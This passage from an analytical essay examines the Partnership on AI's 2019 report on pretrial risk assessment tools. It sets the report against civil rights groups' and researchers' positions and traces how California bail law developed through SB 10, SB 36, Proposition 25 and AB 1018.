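The report is a little milder. Its first option is for jurisdictions to stop using the tools in detention decisions until someone shows that the problems have been overcome, a moratorium rather than a permanent ban. Its second is to try to improve the tools. The authors do not clearly tell courts to stop using them in the meantime, though the executive summary refers to addressing the requirements "before further use". They did not believe that any existing tool would meet properly set standards on all ten points. They also reported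 that many members worried officials would set standards that were easy to meet.

The Partnership was more open to using scores for release. The executive summary suggests that "it might be reasonable" to use the tools to release more people automatically, provided that nobody is detained automatically without a timely individualized hearing. Wrongly scoring someone as low risk can also do harm, but the Partnership gave priority to reducing mass incarceration. If everyone who isn't released automatically has to wait in jail, the score determines who waits there, which makes the distinction between automatic release and automatic detention hard to maintain in practice.

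Ochigame's essay in The Intercept quotes what it calls "the final version of the statement", and the quotations match the press release almost exactly. The list of topics is identical, including a stray comma among the semicolons. In the sentence that Ochigame calls a "meek concession", the essay has "can never justly be detained" and the press release has "can never be justly detained". The report makes the point differently, saying that members had no consensus on the question. Ochigame was therefore almost certainly quoting the press release, or a text that the staff reused in it.

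In the press release, the two-way recommendation comes immediately after the list of topics. Ochigame quotes the list but mentions neither the recommendation nor the report. The December 2018 draft may not have included this advice, so the omission does not show that the colleagues' objections were wrong when they made them. But the essay appeared eight months after the press release, and its readers would not learn that the Partnership had presented avoiding the tools as one of two acceptable options.

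The Partnership probably never filed a separate statement with the Judicial Council. None appears to be public, and the report cites comments sent to the council by Upturn, the AI Now Institute and others, but none from the Partnership. Several members and contributors filed their own. Human Rights Watch (2018) wrote on 10 December that the draft rules contained "no meaningful safeguards against abuse" of the tools. The council stopped work on the rules in January, according to a notice on the Judicial Council of California's *SB 10* page, so the Partnership would have had no reason to file later.

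Some of the Partnership's language may have reached the council anyway. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group and member of the Partnership, asked in its comments what trade-offs would "ensure justice and lower the massive social costs of incarceration". In its report, the Partnership tells policymakers to choose trade-offs that "ensure just outcomes and lower the social costs of detention". Both groups also demanded audit trails, confidence estimates and separate scores for separate risks. Either EFF drew on the shared draft or the Partnership's staff later borrowed from EFF. EFF went further on one point, asking that any decision to detain a medium-risk person rest entirely on factors other than the score.

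### SB 10's rule for high-risk people

The Partnership discussed SB 10's thresholds but not its rule that everyone classed as high risk must stay in jail until arraignment. That rule was unacceptable by the report's standard. It also contradicted the Judicial Council's assurance on its public SB 10 page that "in every case the judicial officer can override the recommendation".

The draft rules from the Judicial Council of California had treated detention in this category as based on the score alone, though a defender of the law could say that the category rested on a whole investigation. If the prosecutor sought detention at arraignment, the hearing could come as much as three court days later. A defender could argue that this wait was short. The Partnership accepted that a hearing may take some time, and noted that many jurisdictions allow 24 or 48 hours of detention without one.

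SB 10 comes closer to the Partnership's standard at that hearing. Under Section 1320.20 of the California Penal Code (2019), the score could not have been the only ground for detention, but it could have helped to create a presumption that the defendant had to rebut.

The label itself would still have failed Requirement 3, because it covered both the risk of missing court and the risk of a new crime. A person likely to miss a hearing because they lacked childcare could be held until arraignment under the same rule as a person likely to attack someone. The law required courts to start using the tools on 1 October 2019, about five months after the Partnership wrote that it knew of no tool that would meet its standards.

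## Was the Partnership's position softer than its critics', and did it matter?

Ochigame claims that the Partnership's position on risk assessment tools was softer than its critics', that corporate interest made it softer, and that the position affected policy. Any one of these claims could be true without the others. The critics published their views in 2018 and 2019, so readers can compare the positions.

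### The civil rights groups

In the summer of 2018, a few months before the Partnership's staff began their draft, more than 100 civil rights, digital rights and community groups signed the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' statement *Pretrial Risk Assessments*. They wanted courts to end money bail and release most people without using risk scores. The signatories included the ACLU and EFF, both members of the Partnership.

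The groups also set conditions for places that used the tools anyway. A tool must never recommend detention. If it did not recommend release, it should only trigger a prompt hearing, and the judge did not need to see the score. Toolmakers should treat wrongly flagging someone as much worse than wrongly clearing someone. If an independent audit did not show that a tool had reduced the number of people detained, courts should stop using it until it was recalibrated.

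In December 2018 Upturn, AI Now and five other organizations applied these principles to California's draft rules. In their comments, the AI Now Institute's *Proposed California Rules of Court 4.10 and 4.40* (2018), they argued that the scores measure the wrong risk. SB 10 let a judge detain someone only if no condition of release would be enough, but a tool estimates the risk if the person gets no help. Suppose that 30 of every 100 people with a certain profile miss court, but only 10 would if the court sent them text messages. The tool reports a risk of 30 percent, but the judge needs to know that text messages would reduce it to 10 percent. The coalition accepted that a score might help a court pick out people to release at once, or choose conditions of release.

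The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' press release for the shared statement, *More than 100 Civil Rights, Digital Justice, and Community-Based Organizations Raise Concerns*, includes an example from the Brooklyn Community Bail Fund, which pays bail for people who can't afford it. New York City's tool rated 88 percent of the fund's clients as a moderate to high flight risk and did not recommend releasing them, yet 95 percent of clients made every court date. Even if everyone who missed a date was in the flagged group, about 94 percent of that group never missed one. The rating predicted missed court dates poorly for the fund's clients, though they may not be typical of defendants.

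### Why violence before trial is hard to predict

Barabas and colleagues, a group led from the MIT Media Lab, went further than the civil rights groups. They wrote that the tools' problems "cannot be resolved with technical fixes" and recommended other reforms. Of the 27 people who eventually signed, 18 had signed a version sent to an Illinois court commission on 30 June 2019. Ochigame and Ito were among them. Ito's earlier email had criticized only the tools' performance.

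Their main statistical argument is that violence before trial is too rare to predict. They took their figures from the data behind the Public Safety Assessment, a tool developed by the Laura and John Arnold Foundation (now Arnold Ventures). Of the people the tool flagged for violence, 92 percent were not arrested for a violent crime before trial, compared with 98 percent of those it did not flag.

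Suppose the tool flags 100 of 1,000 people. At those rates, police would arrest 8 of the 100 for a violent crime, and 18 of the other 900. A court that jailed everyone flagged would hold 92 people who would not have been arrested for violence to prevent 8 arrests, and the other 18 arrests would still happen. The researchers pointed out that a tool designed to be right as often as possible would predict no violence from anyone. In this example, that prediction would be right for 974 of the 1,000 people, while the flag would be right for 890.

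The flag still carries some information. People with a flag were four times as likely to be arrested for violence as people without one, and a court could use that to decide whom to supervise more closely. The researchers also noted that fewer than half of reported violent crimes lead to an arrest, so some of the 92 may have committed violent crimes without being caught.

The researchers also argued that no tool can distinguish one person's risk of violence from another's, because a reliable range for an individual might run from 20 to 60 percent and nearly everyone's ranges would overlap. This argument is less convincing, because individual ranges can overlap even when two groups differ, as the 8 percent and 2 percent groups do. The figures make a better case against detention in particular, since a court would have to jail more than 12 people to prevent one arrest.

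Toolmakers could fix some of the problems the researchers described. They could report "8 percent" instead of a warning flag. This might help because, in a study the researchers cited, people guessed that a risk label meant more than twice the true rate of reoffending. Toolmakers could also define danger more narrowly than Colorado's tool, which counted any new criminal filing, including those for traffic stops, as a threat to public safety. But violence before trial would still be rare, and most people flagged for it would still not be arrested for it.

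### How much softer was the Partnership?

Arnold Ventures was the most favorable to the tools. Its *Statement of Support for Partnership on AI's Risk Assessment Recommendations* (2019) said the tools could reduce racial bias if they were open to study and improvement. But Arnold Ventures did not want scores to replace hearings. The December comments quote its advice that courts hold a due process hearing before intentionally detaining anyone.

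| | Should courts use the tools? | May scores support detention? | Can the flaws be fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights and others, summer 2018 | No, but strict conditions if they do | Never | Partly |
| AI Now Institute, Upturn and others, December 2018 | No, but if they do, only to help with release | Not with current tools | Partly, but every tool will be unfair by some measure |
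| Partnership on AI, April 2019 | Either avoid them for detention or meet ten requirements | Not with current tools; no agreement on better ones | Members disagreed |
| Barabas and colleagues, mid-2019 | No, turn to other reforms | No, they exaggerate the danger | No |
| Arnold Ventures, April 2019 | Yes | Only with a hearing | Yes, with research and training |

The Partnership's position on using current tools to detain people was close to that of the civil rights groups. They differed more over whether courts should use the tools at all. The civil rights groups first asked for reform without the tools and offered safeguards as a fallback. The Partnership spent most of its report on requirements and presented avoiding the tools as one of two acceptable choices. It never said that courts should reject them outright. Its ten requirements also did not include a fall in detention, which the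 civil rights groups had in effect required.

Ochigame is right that the Partnership's position was softer than its critics'. When the staff started drafting in November 2018, they could have followed the firmer shared statement, which two of the Partnership's members had already signed.

Arnold Ventures' reaction also fits Ochigame's worry about legitimation, because it shows how a toolmaker could present a critical report as support for its work. Four days after the report came out, the foundation said it agreed with "the list of principles" and called the recommendations "an important step forward". It did not mention that the Partnership knew of no tool that met the list, or that one of the recommendations was to stop using the tools for detention.

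But Upturn also endorsed the report, only months after telling California that jurisdictions should not use the tools. Upturn evidently thought a list of demanding requirements could help its cause.

The civil rights groups were also less opposed to technical fixes than Ochigame's contrast suggests. In the shared statement, they proposed "corrective weights" to counteract biased policing, much the same method the Partnership later described for arrest records. Many such groups had supported earlier versions of SB 10, which, according to the December comments, would have required tools to be equally accurate for every racial group.

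Ochigame was comparing the Partnership with people who rejected the tools unconditionally, such as the grassroots coalition and the colleagues at the Media Lab. By that standard, the ACLU and Upturn would also look rather soft.

### Did companies make it softer?

Groups with no product to protect also wrote conditions for using the tools, because they expected courts to use them whatever anyone said. This makes corporate pressure less necessary to explain the Partnership's position. The Partnership also needed wording that its divided members could all accept, which would explain any softness in its text.

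It is also unclear how much of this market belongs to companies. Barabas and colleagues wrote that most risk assessments are proprietary. California's Judicial Council wrote in a 2025 letter that the developers of the pretrial tools its courts use are "nonprofits, universities, and state government". Both may be right, since the researchers were writing about tools across the country, but in California technology companies apparently did not have the most direct stake in the tools.

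Access Now, an international digital rights group, resigned from the Partnership in October 2020. It said that the role for civil society groups like itself was shrinking, and that it had not found that the Partnership changed the attitudes of its corporate members or got them to consult civil society systematically. It also noted its support for banning some uses of facial recognition.

Access Now's complaint resembles what one of Ochigame's colleagues had written about the nonprofits' lack of power, and it came from a group with experience inside the Partnership. It supports the view that companies could belong to the Partnership without giving much up. But Access Now did not accuse the companies of rewriting a statement about bail, which is different from ignoring civil society.

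### SB 36 and Proposition 25

The Partnership could not have influenced the Judicial Council's rules for SB 10, because the council never adopted any. SB 36, a second bill by Senator Hertzberg, is a better candidate for the Partnership's influence. It passed its final votes 79–0 in the Assembly and 40–0 in the Senate. The governor signed it on 8 October 2019, according to LegiScan's *CA SB36* (2019).

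SB 36 lets courts keep using risk assessment tools but requires each pretrial tool to be validated at least once every three years. The Judicial Council must also publish a yearly report on the tools, including how accurate their predictions are by gender, race and ethnicity. In Ochigame's terms, this is a moderate rule. It overlaps with the Partnership's requirements on bias and audits but is much weaker than the full list.

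The Partnership probably did not inspire SB 36, given the timing. Hertzberg had promised legislation on racial bias when SB 10 passed, and he introduced SB 36 on 3 December 2018, nearly five months before the Partnership's report. The Legislature amended the bill in June and September 2019, so the report could have affected the details. But earlier versions of SB 10 already included the idea of testing tools for racial bias, and they went further than SB 36. They would have required equal accuracy, whereas SB 36 requires the council to report how accurate the tools are.

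In November 2020, Californians voted on Proposition 25, which would decide whether SB 10 took effect. About 56 percent voted "no," which repealed the law and kept money bail in place.

The vote on SB 10 is hard to read as a verdict on algorithms, because the bail industry campaigned for a "no" to stay in business, while Human Rights Watch and JusticeLA did so because they wanted to end money bail without risk scores. John Raphling of Human Rights Watch told Courthouse News that the scores had a "thin veneer of scientific accuracy" that made them harder to challenge than a judge. Sam Lewis of the Anti-Recidivism Coalition, which supported the measure, saw SB 10 as a first step that legislators could improve, and thought SB 36 had already strengthened the checks for racial bias.

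The defeat also had a drawback that was often obscured by the argument over algorithms. The Public Policy Institute of California, a nonpartisan research group, estimated that under SB 10 nearly 276,000 people a year would go home within 12 hours of booking, Courthouse News reported. About 142,500 of them were being held for around two days under the existing system. Most would have been people accused of minor misdemeanors, whom SB 10 released without any risk assessment. Critics who thought the rest of the law would jail more people could still reasonably oppose it, but they were giving up a large and fairly certain benefit.

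California's courts could still use risk scores after the vote. It removed the statewide requirement to use them, along with SB 10's new rules on release and detention. Reformers who voted "no" to avoid the tools were left with both the tools and money bail.

### The courts ask for an exemption

In 2025 the Legislature considered another set of rules that could have covered the tools, Assembly Bill 1018 (AB 1018) by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. The bill would have regulated automated systems that help make important decisions about people. The 2025 version required developers to evaluate their systems and gave people a right to appeal decisions.

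The Judicial Council of California opposed AB 1018 unless the Legislature exempted tools used by the courts. In a letter dated 19 August, *AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan), as amended July 17, 2025* (2025), the council argued that the developers of pretrial tools had neither the money nor the financial motive to comply and would probably not change their tools, so the courts might lose them. It warned that defendants would then wait in jail for much longer.

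The council estimated that complying would cost $200 million to $300 million a year, and that doing the work by hand would cost $120 million to over $200 million. Those figures cover many tools besides pretrial ones, including a website that reduces traffic fines for people with low incomes. It gave no separate figure for pretrial decisions, and it had an obvious reason to make the costs look high.

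The council also argued that the bill overlooked "existing guardrails" such as SB 36. This is close to the pattern Ochigame warned about, in which a moderate rule becomes a reason to avoid a stricter one. Here, though, a court system was making the argument to defend tools it used itself, and the rule came from the Legislature.

The Judicial Council of California's *Senate Floor Alert* (2025) cited the SB 36 reports to show senators that the guardrails worked, saying the reports found the tools "generally accurate" in predicting reoffending and court appearance. It cited a report from January 2023 and gave no figures by race, although SB 36 requires them. Average accuracy can hide larger errors about one group. If the council measured reoffending by arrests, even equal accuracy across groups would not answer the objection about biased policing.

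CalMatters (2025) reported that Bauer-Kahan delayed the bill until 2026 to allow more time for talks with the governor and more than 70 opponents. The bill was much narrower when it returned. OCBC, a business group, wrote in *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated* (2026) that the August 2026 amendments dropped the impact assessments and outside audits, but that it still opposed the bill.

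The last version, in GovBuddy's *AB 1018* (2026), covered decisions about jobs, education, housing, health care, financial services, insurance and government benefits or services. It did not mention bail or criminal courts, so it probably would not have covered pretrial tools even without an explicit exemption.

The bill never reached that point. Its last recorded step was on 30 August 2026, when the Senate ordered it to a third reading, the stage before a final vote (CalMatters, *AB 1018*, 2026). The California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Summary* (2026) lists no action on it over the next two days, as the session closed. Alajaji noted in November that the two-year session had adjourned (*Reflecting on Digital Rights Wins and Losses in Sacramento*, 2026), so AB 1018 died without a final Senate vote.
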